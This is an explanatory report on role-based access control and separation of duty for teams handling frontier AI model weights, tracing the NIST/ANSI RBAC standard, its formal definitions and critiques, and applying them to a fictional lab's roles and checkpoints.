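# Role-based access control and separation of duty for teams that handle frontier model weights

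## What do roles have to do with protecting model weights?

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a method of deciding who may do what on a computer system. An organisation attaches permissions to job roles, such as nurse or payroll clerk, and then assigns people to those roles. RBAC has long been the dominant form of access control in commercial software. It is particularly useful to developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) because their most valuable asset, the model weights, is a set of files that many employees need to work with. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of such developers, lists RBAC among the schemes readers might adopt in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices.

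### Weights, checkpoints and why anyone would want them

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training adjusts these numbers, often over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes the result as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that researchers can resume after a hardware failure or compare different stages. A late checkpoint, usually after some further tuning, becomes the model that customers use.

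The motive for stealing a frontier model's weights is economic. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the figures show how much more it costs to train a model than to use one. A thief who has the weights avoids paying for the data, computing and research behind them, and needs only some hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights.

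A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. When a customer misuses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can notice and close the account. The developer can do neither when a copy runs on someone else's machine. Özcan and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can remove the built-in safeguards at minimal cost by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. The same is true of a stolen copy.

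Altering weights gets less attention than stealing them. RAND sets the subject aside to concentrate on theft. But an attacker may want to manipulate a model rather than copy it, as the trade publication SecurityWeek points out, and a damaged model can be hard to recognise. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that looked harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. Someone who did this deliberately would presumably hide it more carefully. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, addresses both harms. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the safety framework that the law requires of developers must cover protection of unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly also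 lists modification alongside theft among the events that can count as a "critical safety incident".

Weights suit access control better than most secrets in an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can gather weights on a few secured servers. A frontier model's weights also take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or reveal them in conversation, and a security team can watch for large transfers out of the building.

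Model weights are of little use if a developer keeps them offline, because researchers need them on the training machines and customers need them on the servers that answer their requests. OpenAI draws a comparison with cryptocurrency, which owners can keep off the internet in "cold wallets". Developers therefore have to let many people work on or near the weights while giving each person as little power over the file as the work allows.

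### One checkpoint's path through a developer

The example lab is a fictional developer with research, infrastructure and security teams, each under a lead. A researcher in the role of Trainer starts a run on the lab's computing cluster, and every few hours the run writes a checkpoint to storage. The Trainer needs to read these checkpoints to resume or inspect the run, and to write new ones. Infrastructure engineers keep the cluster working. Even if they have no interest in the model, they can usually access whatever is on the machines they administer.

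A Storage Operator from the infrastructure team manages the stored checkpoint, making backups, moving files and deleting old ones. Then an Evaluator, another researcher, loads the checkpoint onto a separate set of machines and tests what it can do, whether it will help with dangerous requests and whether its safeguards hold. The Evaluator's job involves running the model but not changing it.

Machines used to evaluate models can matter as much to security as those used to train them. In August 2026, after an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it was raising security standards for the environments where it trains and evaluates models. It said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

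The Evaluator's results go to the Release Approver, who decides whether the model may leave the lab's research systems. If the Approver says yes, a Deployer in the infrastructure team copies the weights to customer-facing servers. Sometimes the weights also go to a customer's own hardware. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, ran on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, guarding particular copies becomes pointless, as RAND observes, so access rules for an open model matter until the day of release.

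The security team rarely opens the checkpoint file. Its Access Administrator assigns people to roles and removes them, and its Auditor reads the logs of who did what. Neither needs to read the weights. The Access Administrator still has a great deal of power over the checkpoint, because assigning the wrong person to a role can give that person access to it.

By the time a customer first uses a model, the lab has copies of its weights in storage, in backup, on the evaluation machines and on the public-facing servers. People in half a dozen jobs have handled one of those copies or had some authority over one.

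### Insiders, stolen accounts and mistakes

Some of those people could do harm with their legitimate access. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a company's hiring process among the ways an attacker could get at weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. The experts differed a good deal over the more exotic attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, a view based on informed judgement rather than a count of cases. A Trainer could copy the weights and sell them, or tamper with them. An Evaluator could record a pass for a test that the model failed, which would corrupt the evaluation but leave the weights intact.

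Even if every employee is loyal, an outsider can get into an employee's account by tricking someone into giving up a password, guessing it, or finding exposed credentials. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) lists "unauthorized internal access and employee account compromise" together as risks that the same access controls reduce. This grouping makes sense because the server cannot distinguish the intruder from the employee, and in both cases the account's permissions set the first limit on the damage. The most likely harm from an intruder is theft. A capable intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file untouched, so the owner may never find out, as SecurityWeek notes. The intruder can also overwrite checkpoints if the employee's account has permission to do so.

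Some mistakes make theft easier. RAND's catalogue of attack routes includes wrongly configured systems and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, both of which usually start as oversights that someone else then exploits. Other mistakes corrupt the model or its evaluation directly. An engineer might overwrite the wrong checkpoint, an Evaluator might test last week's version and sign off this week's, or a researcher's routine fine-tuning might weaken a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep backups and recovery procedures against corruption, tampering and loss. These help once someone has noticed that the file is wrong, but they don't correct a sign-off on the wrong version.

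### Least privilege and the second key

Security engineers bring two principles to these dangers, both older than the AI industry. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on computers that many people share, set out eight design principles. One was least privilege, which holds that every user and every program should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mainly of accidents and errors. For example, a user without permission to delete a file cannot delete it by mistake. They added that the principle shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

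For the example lab, least privilege means that the Evaluator can run a checkpoint but cannot alter it, and perhaps cannot copy it. RAND says that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so a developer can let people query the model through a restricted interface without letting them read the weights. With such an interface, an intruder who steals the Evaluator's password can query the model but must find another weakness to steal the file.

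Least privilege helps less with the Trainer, whose job is to write weights. Even the narrowest permissions that allow this job also allow a good deal of sabotage. Separation of duty addresses such cases by requiring at least two people to complete a sensitive task. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* compares this to a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys. Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea "separation of privilege" and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. Once different people hold the two keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. These correspond closely to the lab's three dangers, which are an honest mistake, an outsider using someone else's identity, and a disloyal employee.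 The protection covers only single failures, so two colluding employees, or one intruder with both of their accounts, can still open the vault.

A vault can require two people to act together to open it. Businesses more often divide a task into steps and give the steps to different people. The Frontier Model Forum lists these arrangements separately, as "quorum-based access" and separation of duties. The classic account of separation of duties is a paper that David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented in April 1987. They argued that computer security research had served the defence establishment's wish to keep secrets and neglected businesses' need to protect records from falsification.

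Their example is a company buying goods, and Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell it in four steps:

1. Someone orders the goods and records the order.
2. The invoice arrives, and someone checks it against the order.
3. The goods arrive, and someone checks them against the invoice.
4. Someone authorises the payment.

An employee who controls all four steps of a purchase can invent an order, approve an invoice from a friend, confirm a delivery that never came and send the money. Putting a different person on every step would prevent this, but Li and colleagues think that may be stricter than the company needs. The company could let the person who places the order also record the invoice, as long as at least three people take part and nobody both orders goods and authorises payment for them.

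These checks rely on people rather than better software because, as Clark and Wilson explained, a computer normally has no sensors in the outside world. It can compare an invoice with an order, but it cannot detect whether there are crates on the loading dock. When several people each report on a different step, the record is more likely to match the facts, because falsifying it takes more than one liar. Evaluation results have much the same weakness. A storage system can confirm that a test report exists and names the right checkpoint, but a second person has to judge whether the tests were the right ones and whether the Evaluator reported them honestly.

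NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that a committee set out to gather some forty to fifty professionals to test and develop the paper's approach, and that they met in Massachusetts that October. A frontier developer shares both the military's need to keep secrets and a purchasing department's need to trust its own records.

### From lists of names to roles

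To apply either principle, a developer needs a record of who may do what. The obvious choice is an access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as a list of those with authority to use a particular object. Suppose the example lab has 30 Evaluators and 200 checkpoints. Listing each person for each checkpoint takes 6,000 entries, and when one Evaluator moves to another team, somebody has to find and remove 200 of them. With RBAC, the lab gives the Evaluator role permission to run the 200 checkpoints and assigns 30 people to the role, which takes 230 entries. When an Evaluator changes teams, the Access Administrator deletes one entry, and that person loses access to every checkpoint. Li and colleagues report that people often credit RBAC's commercial success to this simpler administration and to the ease of enforcing business rules. For weights, the rules probably matter more. An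 access control list can show that an employee may both write a checkpoint and approve its release, but it doesn't identify the combination as a problem. With roles, the lab can decide once that no Trainer may also be a Release Approver, and the rule will cover people it has not yet hired.

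## What does the NIST standard define, and where did it come from?

To enforce a rule such as "no Trainer may also be a Release Approver", a lab needs software whose roles work the way the rule assumes. Buyers could not count on this in the 1990s, when makers of databases, operating systems and security tools were all adding roles to their products. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) complained in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* that people used different words for the same concepts and had agreed on little. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to define a common vocabulary and a list of functions that any role-based access control (RBAC) product should have. This work became the standard now called INCITS 359.

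### From a conference paper to a proposal

Roles are older than the research on them. In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007) mention banking systems of the 1970s that used roles under other names. Two NIST researchers, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), introduced the formal model in *Role-Based Access Controls*, a paper they gave at a security conference in Baltimore. At the time, the US government's criteria for secure computers recognised two kinds of access control. Under mandatory access control, the system compares a secrecy label on the information with the reader's clearance, which suits the military. Under discretionary access control, users with access to a file may give others access too, and most people assumed that this was good enough for companies and civilian agencies.

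Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought discretionary access control, which lets users grant others access to information they control, was wrong for many organizations because employees seldom own the information they work with. A hospital allows a doctor to prescribe medicine, but the doctor cannot pass that authority to a nurse. Similarly, a Trainer at the example lab needs to read checkpoints but has no right to decide who else may read them.

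Their model has three rules. A user can do nothing without an active role, the user must be authorised to take that role, and the user can carry out only the transactions authorised for it. They defined a transaction as a program tied to particular data, and used a bank to show why the program matters. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. A system can therefore separate the two jobs by controlling which program each person may run, but not by controlling only access to files.

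In 1996 Ravi Sandhu, Edward Coyne, Hal Feinstein and Charles Youman published a family of four models, usually called RBAC96. As NIST describes them, RBAC0 contains users, roles and permissions. RBAC1 adds a role hierarchy to RBAC0, RBAC2 adds constraints such as separation of duty to RBAC0, and RBAC3 has both. A system can therefore implement either hierarchies or constraints alone. Sandhu (1998) explained in *Role-Based Access Control* that the models form a family because RBAC systems range from very simple to quite sophisticated, which makes a single definitive model hard to construct.

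Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) then combined the two lines of work in a proposal for a standard, which they presented at a workshop in Berlin. They arranged the features in four levels, each of which included everything below it and added one requirement:

1. Flat RBAC has users, roles and permissions.
2. Hierarchical RBAC adds role hierarchies.
3. Constrained RBAC adds separation of duty.
4. Symmetric RBAC adds permission-role review, the ability to look up which permissions belong to which roles.

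### Why four levels became one core

Trent Jaeger and Jonathon Tidswell published a rebuttal in the same workshop's proceedings. According to *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, by Li, Byun and Bertino, Jaeger and Tidswell objected that the proposal left implementers to settle many questions without guidance, and that many of its concepts were vague or needlessly restrictive. They also argued that the levels above flat RBAC did not build on one another.

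The example lab shows why this last objection mattered. Suppose the lab is considering a product that can stop a Trainer from becoming a Release Approver but has no role hierarchy. Constrained RBAC requires a hierarchy, so the product would rank as flat RBAC, the same as a product with no separation rules. The ranking would not show the feature the lab cared about most. RBAC96 had avoided this problem by treating hierarchies and constraints as independent. In their proposal, Sandhu and colleagues had also sketched an alternative that kept constraints and symmetry outside the ordered sequence.

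The 2001 revision abandoned the levels. Ferraiolo and colleagues wrote that any single model "would either include or exclude too much". They required only core RBAC and made role hierarchies, static separation of duty (SSD) and dynamic separation of duty (DSD) optional components that a vendor could add in any combination. Permission-role review also became optional, because many well-accepted RBAC systems did not offer it. A feature could enter the standard only if it was well understood in the research literature and existed in at least one commercial product or reference implementation. This requirement helps explain why the standard's separation rules are fairly simple. Researchers had already devised more elaborate rules, but Ferraiolo and colleagues knew of no commercial product that used them.

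The hierarchy component comes in a general version and a limited, tree-shaped one. A vendor can choose either version or neither, and can include or omit each of SSD and DSD, which makes twelve possible packages, not counting the optional review functions.

ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004) requires a conforming product to implement only the core functions, so a product can conform without any separation of duty. A lab that buys software to protect weights therefore has to ask which optional components the software includes.

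Jaeger and Tidswell had also wanted the standard to cover administration, the rules about who may change roles and assignments. The final text has commands for making such changes but no model of who may use them. Li and colleagues thought the omission was probably right, because researchers had not yet agreed on how to model administration.

### Approval, revision and present status

NIST's draft went to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), whose members included Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, in October 2001. After a public review and some changes, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved it in February 2004 as ANSI INCITS 359-2004. The standard is voluntary, as are all American National Standards. *Role Based Access Control*, NIST's project home page, cites an analysis by the research firm RTI International that found most users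 in enterprises of 500 or more were using RBAC by 2010.

In a 2003 comment on the draft standard, now in the mailing-list archive of the standards consortium OASIS, a reader called the definition of a permission rather limited. The reader pointed out that organisations usually attach conditions to access, such as the time of day or the network address a request comes from. The 2004 standard kept the simple definition, under which a role either has a permission or does not.

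In response, the 2012 revision split the subject between two standards. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2012) keeps the old structure, with a reference model that defines the terms and a functional specification that lists what the software must do. It covers only constraints that the RBAC system can evaluate from its own records, namely separation of duty and cardinality (numerical limits, such as how many people may hold a role). The companion standard, INCITS's *Role Based Access Control Policy Enhanced* (2012), covers conditions outside the system, which may change from minute to minute. Its summary acknowledges the criticism that RBAC is hard to set up and inflexible where circumstances change quickly.

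NIST has since archived its RBAC project and warns that its pages may be out of date. This does not affect the standard, which INCITS maintains. INCITS reaffirmed it in 2017 and 2022, and ANSI's online store lists the 2022 reaffirmation of INCITS's *Role Based Access Control* (2012) as the most recent edition, with no amendments or corrections.

### Core RBAC in symbols

The 2004 text defines core RBAC with sets and relations. It starts from four sets:

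- USERS, the people who use the system. The standard limits the term to human beings, for simplicity.
- ROLES, the job functions.
- OBS, the objects that need protection, such as files, database tables or printers.
- OPS, the operations that people can perform on objects. ANSI defines an operation as an executable program, so it can be as general as "read" or as narrow as one particular procedure.

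A permission combines an operation with an object, as in (read, checkpoint 41). The standard is inconsistent here, because its formula for the set of permissions, PRMS, makes each permission a set of such pairs, while the function that decides requests looks up one pair at a time. Treating a permission as a single pair keeps the rest of the standard consistent.

Two relations connect these sets. User assignment, UA, records who holds which role, and permission assignment, PA, records what each role may do:

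UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES

PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES

USERS × ROLES is the set of all possible pairings of a user with a role, and UA is the subset of pairings that the organisation has made. A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users. The same is true of permissions and roles. No relation links users directly to permissions, so users can get access only through roles.

Core RBAC also has a set of sessions. Each session `s` belongs to one user, `session_users(s)`, and has a set of active roles, `session_roles(s)`. The user chooses which roles to activate but can choose only from those that UA gives them:

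`session_roles(s)` ⊆ { r ∈ ROLES | (`session_users(s)`, r) ∈ UA }

The permissions available in the session are all those that belong to at least one active role:

`avail_session_perms(s)` = ⋃ `assigned_permissions(r)`, for every r in `session_roles(s)`

When a request arrives, a function called CheckAccess takes the session, the operation and the object. It returns "true" if PA gives that permission to at least one of the session's active roles, and "false" otherwise. The function ignores roles that the user holds but has not activated.

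### The example lab's people and permissions

Seven of the lab's employees are enough to fill every role. The lab's UA relation, limited to these seven, contains eleven pairs:

| Person | Team | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Research | Trainer, Evaluator |
| Igor | Research | Evaluator |
| Ruth | Research | Research Lead, Release Approver |
| Wen | Infrastructure | Storage Operator |
| Paulo | Infrastructure | Infrastructure Lead, Deployer |
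| Hilde | Security | Access Administrator |
| Omar | Security | Security Lead, Auditor |

The PA relation says what each role allows. For a single checkpoint, number 41, and the records that go with it, the lab might write:

| Role | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | read, write | checkpoint 41 |
| Evaluator | run | checkpoint 41 |
| Evaluator | write | evaluation report 41 |
| Release Approver | read | evaluation report 41 |
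| Release Approver | sign | release record 41 |
| Deployer | read | release record 41 |
| Deployer | deploy | checkpoint 41 |
| Storage Operator | back up, move, delete | checkpoint 41 |
| Auditor | read | access log |
| Access Administrator | view, change | role assignments |
| Research, Infrastructure and Security Leads | read | their own team's work plan |

Several of these operations are narrow programs of the kind Ferraiolo and Kuhn had in mind. "Run" is a restricted interface for querying the model, and "deploy" copies the weights only to the customer-facing servers. Both programs must read the weights to work, but the person who starts them never receives a copy.

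The lead roles have very few permissions. In core RBAC, a role has only the permissions assigned to it in PA, however senior its title, so Ruth cannot read a checkpoint just because she manages people who can.

All this holds only for requests that pass through CheckAccess. If Wen can log in to the storage machine as its administrator and open the disk directly, the table does not restrict him. The lab has to close such routes by other means before its roles accurately describe who can reach the weights.

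### Two requests to read a checkpoint

Dana opens a session to test checkpoint 41, with only her Evaluator role active. The system allows this because Evaluator is one of the two roles UA assigns her. The session has two permissions, to run the checkpoint and to write the evaluation report.

She then tries to open the checkpoint file itself. CheckAccess checks whether any active role has the permission (read, checkpoint 41). Evaluator is the only active role, and PA does not give it that permission, so the system denies the request. Dana's other role would allow the request, but it is inactive.

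To open the file, Dana asks the system to add Trainer to her session. The AddActiveRole function checks that Dana, the session and the role exist, that the session is hers, that the role is not already active, and that UA assigns it to her. All of these conditions are met, so Trainer becomes active. When she repeats her request, CheckAccess finds that PA gives Trainer permission to read checkpoint 41, and the file opens.

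Igor is not assigned the Trainer role in UA, so AddActiveRole fails and he has to ask Hilde for the role.

The refusal Dana receives protects the lab mostly against accidents. While she works as an Evaluator, a mistyped command cannot overwrite the checkpoint she is testing. But an intruder who takes over her session can also ask to add the Trainer role, and none of the conditions for AddActiveRole requires fresh proof of identity. A lab that wants role activation to slow an intruder has to add its own step, such as a second login.

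Even the protection against accidents depends on which roles the product activates when a session starts. An annex to the standard says that a new session begins with a default set of active roles, which the user can then change. A vendor could include every role in that default. Dana would then have Trainer active from the moment she logged in, and few people bother to switch off access they might need later.

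### What the core leaves to the vendor

Suppose Hilde removes Dana from the Trainer role while Dana has a session open with that role active. Under the ANSI standard, the implementer decides whether the system ends the session, switches off the role within it, or waits for the session to finish normally. Waiting does little harm when the user is a payroll clerk who logs out at five o'clock. But research sessions can stay open much longer, and an employee who has just been dismissed could keep reading checkpoints through one. A lab should find out which of the three its software does before it has to revoke someone's access.

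For access review, a conforming product must be able to list the users assigned to a role and the roles assigned to a user. The 2001 revision made listing a role's permissions optional. With only the required functions, Omar, the Auditor, can find out that Dana is a Trainer but not what a Trainer may do.

Omar's most important question is probably "Who can read checkpoint 41?", and even the optional functions do not list those people directly. One of them takes a user and an object and returns the operations that the user may perform on the object. If the lab has bought a product that includes this optional function, a short script can run it for every employee and collect the names for which the result includes "read".

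### Should sessions be compulsory?

In their 2007 critique, Li and colleagues proposed moving sessions from the core to an optional component. They were thinking of enterprise security management products, such as IBM's Tivoli, which let a company administer roles in one place. These products translate role assignments into accounts, groups and access lists on the company's other systems. Employees log in to those systems directly to reach files, so the management products do not decide individual requests and have no sessions. They therefore did not conform to the standard as written, although Li and colleagues considered them among the most important uses of RBAC.

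Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied in the same issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. They called sessions a critical part of RBAC because sessions distinguish roles from the user groups that operating systems had long offered. A member of five groups always has the access of all five, but sessions let a person with five roles activate only one or two. Without sessions, every role is always active, which can violate least privilege.

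They also denied that the standard excluded central management products, arguing that such a product could meet it in combination with the systems it manages. Their example was NIST's own Role Control Center, which creates groups on the managed systems to represent roles. When a user logs in to one of these systems, the session carries the groups that the Role Control Center has granted, and those count as the active roles.

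This example supports their case less than they thought. As they describe it, the login session includes the groups the user belongs to, and they mention no step where the user chooses among them. So Dana would always log in with both Trainer and Evaluator active. The combined system would have sessions in name but lack the selective activation that they say makes sessions worth having. They did concede that systems that always activate every role might be useful in practice and that a later edition could recognise them. The scope of the 2012 edition still lists creating sessions and activating roles among an RBAC system's functions.

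A frontier developer that administers roles centrally and copies them to its training cluster, evaluation machines and checkpoint storage is in the position that Li and colleagues described. It has to check separately whether each system that holds a copy of the weights allows Dana to connect as an Evaluator only. This matters far more than whether the central product conforms to the standard.

### One active role or several?

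Li and colleagues' second proposal concerned sessions. The standard requires that users be able to exercise several roles at once, and its annex explicitly excludes products that allow only one active role at a time. Li and colleagues cited two such products, the Informix database and Security-Enhanced Linux, a version of the operating system with stricter controls. They wanted these to count as RBAC, and argued that allowing only one active role was often the better design.

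Part of their argument is that it should take extra work to combine roles, not to keep them apart. If Dana can activate only one role at a time, she can't combine a Trainer's permissions with an Evaluator's unless somebody creates a new role that includes both. If she can activate several, she can combine them as soon as Hilde assigns her the second role, unless somebody notices the danger and writes a rule against it. A forgotten step therefore leaves Dana with too little access in a single-role system, which she will complain about, but too much in a multiple-role system, which she may never mention. By Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, the single-role system is better because it fails in the safer direction.

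A single-role system is also easier to check. No session can have more than one role's permissions, so a reviewer can read through the roles one by one. With several active roles, the reviewer has to consider every combination that some user could activate. The difference is small at the example lab, where four people hold two roles each, so there are fourteen possible sets of active roles to check instead of ten single roles. But the number rises steeply as people collect roles. Someone with ten roles could open a session with any of 1,023 combinations, and every new assignment changes the list.

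Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu answered that they had deliberately excluded single-role systems after considerable debate. They argued that if people can have only one role, administrators will build large roles that cover an entire job, which weakens least privilege. Without such large roles, users may have to log off and on many times a day, or they may end up with several accounts each, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account or to keep duties separate. When people can combine roles, administrators can make each role as small as a single task and let users activate only the roles they need.

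Part of this reply applies only to systems that limit a user to one role altogether. Li and colleagues were defending systems in which a user may hold many roles but activate only one at a time, so Dana could keep both of her small roles and switch between them. The worry about oversized roles does apply to work that needs two roles at once. If Dana has to adjust a training run while she watches test results come in, a lab that allows only one active role must either create a combined Trainer-Evaluator role or slow her down. Li and colleagues accepted that drawback and thought it had a benefit, because a role with too much power is much easier to notice in a list of roles than the same power spread across one person's several assignments.

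The better choice probably depends on how many roles an organisation has. Ferraiolo and colleagues, who drafted the standard, wrote in 2001 that the multiple-role requirement seemed appropriate for an organisation with hundreds or thousands of roles but perhaps not for one with tens, and they left open the possibility of a smaller core. The rationale in the 2004 standard repeats most of the surrounding text but omits this qualification. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had also used the singular, "the active role", in their original 1992 model.

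A frontier developer may well have hundreds of roles, but few of them should have access to the weights. The example lab has ten in all, and a mistaken combination could lead to the loss of the model. For roles like these, the arguments for a single active role seem stronger, and the restriction inconveniences few people. The lab can enforce it with a conforming product that includes the optional DSD component, by forbidding any session from having two of these roles active. Dana will then have to drop Evaluator before she can become a Trainer.

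## What happens when senior roles inherit their juniors' access?

Under core RBAC, Ruth's position as Research Lead gives her no access to checkpoints, but the standard's optional hierarchy component can change this. It lets an administrator place one role above another, so that the senior role gains the junior role's permissions. This saves administrators from entering permissions that many roles share separately for each one. The standard, ANSI's *American National Standard for Information Technology* (2004), describes hierarchies as a natural way to reflect "an organization's lines of authority and responsibility". A lab that copies its lines of authority into its role hierarchy gives its senior managers the most access to the weights, though they rarely need any.

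### Senior and junior roles in symbols

A role hierarchy is a relation between roles, written r₁ ≥ r₂ when r₁ is senior to r₂. It has to be a partial order, which means that:

- every role counts as senior to itself (r ≥ r);
- seniority carries through, so if r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₂ ≥ r₃, then r₁ ≥ r₃;
- two different roles cannot each be senior to the other.

The order of roles is "partial" because some roles, such as Trainer and Deployer, may not rank above or below each other. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996), which introduced the RBAC96 family, rules out two roles inheriting from each other because they would be redundant.

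The hierarchy gives each role a wider set of users and a wider set of permissions than the assignment relations UA and PA do:

`authorized_users(r)` = { u ∈ USERS | (u, r′) ∈ UA for some role r′ ≥ r }

`authorized_permissions(r)` = { p ∈ PRMS | (p, r′) ∈ PA for some role r′ with r ≥ r′ }

Members of a senior role are therefore also members of its junior roles, and the senior role inherits the junior roles' permissions. The 2004 text uses r′ ≥ r in both formulas, but Li and colleagues pointed out that the inequality is backwards in the one for permissions. As printed, that formula would give every Trainer the Research Lead's permissions and give the Research Lead nothing from the Trainers.

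A general hierarchy can be any partial order. In a limited hierarchy, each role may have at most one role directly below it. Li and colleagues also found that the printed formula for a limited hierarchy restricts all seniors and juniors instead of only direct ones, which rules out anything taller than two levels, and that the formula for "directly below" uses the wrong pair of roles. Yanhong Liu and Scott Stoller found in *Role-Based Access Control: A Simplified Specification* that the printed definition makes every role directly below itself. Because the command that adds a link to a limited hierarchy rejects any role that already has a junior, a product that followed the text exactly could never add a link.

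In a limited hierarchy, many roles can inherit from the same junior, such as a basic Employee role, but each role can have only one immediate junior. A Research Lead role that inherits directly from both Trainer and Evaluator requires a general hierarchy. Liu and Stoller saw little reason for limited hierarchies, since a role can acquire too much power in other ways. The restriction is still useful for protecting model weights, because it stops an administrator from combining several roles' access by adding a few inheritance links.

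### The organisation chart as a hierarchy

Suppose the lab appoints Nadia to a new role, Lab Head, and copies its organisation chart into the access system:

- Lab Head
  - Research Lead
    - Trainer, Evaluator, Release Approver
  - Infrastructure Lead
    - Storage Operator, Deployer
  - Security Lead
    - Access Administrator, Auditor

For checkpoint 41 and its records, the senior roles now have these permissions:

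| Role | Assigned directly | Inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Research Lead | read research work plan | read, write and run checkpoint 41; read and write evaluation report 41; sign release record 41 |
| Infrastructure Lead | read infrastructure work plan | back up, move, delete and deploy checkpoint 41; read release record 41 |
| Security Lead | read security work plan | read access log; view and change role assignments |
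| Lab Head | none | everything above |

If each operation on each object counts as one permission, inheritance raises the Research Lead's total from one to seven, the Infrastructure Lead's from one to six and the Security Lead's from one to four. The Lab Head inherits all seventeen permissions in the lab's table, although nobody assigned any to that role directly.

Ruth can now alter a checkpoint, write its evaluation report and sign its release without involving anyone else. Omar is supposed to check how Hilde assigns roles as Auditor, but he can now assign them himself. An intruder who takes over Nadia's account can do all of this and deploy the result.

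The authorised users of Trainer have grown from Dana alone to Dana, Ruth and Nadia. An administrator only placed Ruth's and Nadia's roles above Trainer in the hierarchy, and nobody at the lab decided that they should read or write weights. Whenever the lab lets Trainers read a new checkpoint, Ruth and Nadia also gain that permission, without an entry that names either of their roles. A reviewer can easily miss this because the core function AssignedUsers still lists only Dana under Trainer. To see all three, Omar has to run AuthorizedUsers, which comes with the hierarchy component.

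### Why a manager does not need the team's access

Inheritance makes sense in Sandhu and colleagues' medical example, where the specialist physician role inherits from physician, which inherits from health-care provider. Specialists are physicians, so they need whatever access physicians need. *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control* (Moffett and Lupu, 1999) calls this an "isa" hierarchy and distinguishes it from a supervision hierarchy, which records who reports to whom. Ruth's role is above Dana's only in the supervision hierarchy, because a Research Lead supervises a Trainer but is not a kind of Trainer.

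Moffett and Lupu based their case on how large organisations delegate. A manager who delegates a task gives up the power to perform it directly, keeps the power to take it back, and reviews the work afterwards. Supervising also involves advising, appraising, praising and admonishing people, none of which requires access to their files. Ruth needs to know whether Dana's training run is on schedule, which she can learn from a progress report. If she can also change the checkpoint, she may end up reviewing her own work. Moffett (1998) had already warned that inheritance through a hierarchy may conflict with delegation, review and separation of duties.

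*The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank*, a 2001 case study by Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, gives the example of a software company. If the project manager inherits access to code before the senior programmer has released it, the manager may ship bad code because they lack the technical knowledge to recognise it. Similarly, a Lab Head with inherited access could deploy a half-tested checkpoint when under pressure to launch.

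Moffett and Lupu did allow some exceptions. They thought an organisation might let superiors read any completed document that their staff can read, because the principles they were defending protect the integrity of transactions, not confidentiality. That is reasonable for accounts but dangerous for weights, since anyone who can read the file can steal it, and a finished checkpoint is the most valuable one. They also suggested letting access pass up one level so that a superior could cover an unplanned absence, with a review afterwards. At the lab, this would give Ruth access to the weights all year so that she could cover for a few days.

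They also accepted that inheritance might suit expert-led organisations with a very active boss. This last exception is harder to dismiss, because many AI research teams probably fit that description. Ruth may well start training runs herself, in which case the lab can assign her the Trainer role directly. She gets the same access, but it appears under her name, and Hilde can remove it when Ruth stops training models.

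### Users, permissions and activation

"Inherit" can mean three different things, which Li and colleagues separated. If Research Lead is senior to Trainer, the system may apply any of these:

- **User inheritance:** Ruth counts as a user of Trainer and may activate that role.
- **Permission inheritance:** the Research Lead role has the Trainer's permissions, so Ruth can use them without activating Trainer.
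- **Activation inheritance:** when Ruth activates Research Lead, the system activates Trainer as well.

User inheritance, permission inheritance and activation inheritance each let Ruth read checkpoint 41. User inheritance alone serves least privilege best, because in the Research Lead role she has no access to weights until she deliberately activates Trainer. Permission inheritance is more convenient, since she doesn't have to know that a Trainer role exists, but an intruder who takes over her session while she is reading a work plan can also reach the weights. Activation inheritance has the same drawback, but the system records Trainer as active and can apply any rule about which roles may be active together.

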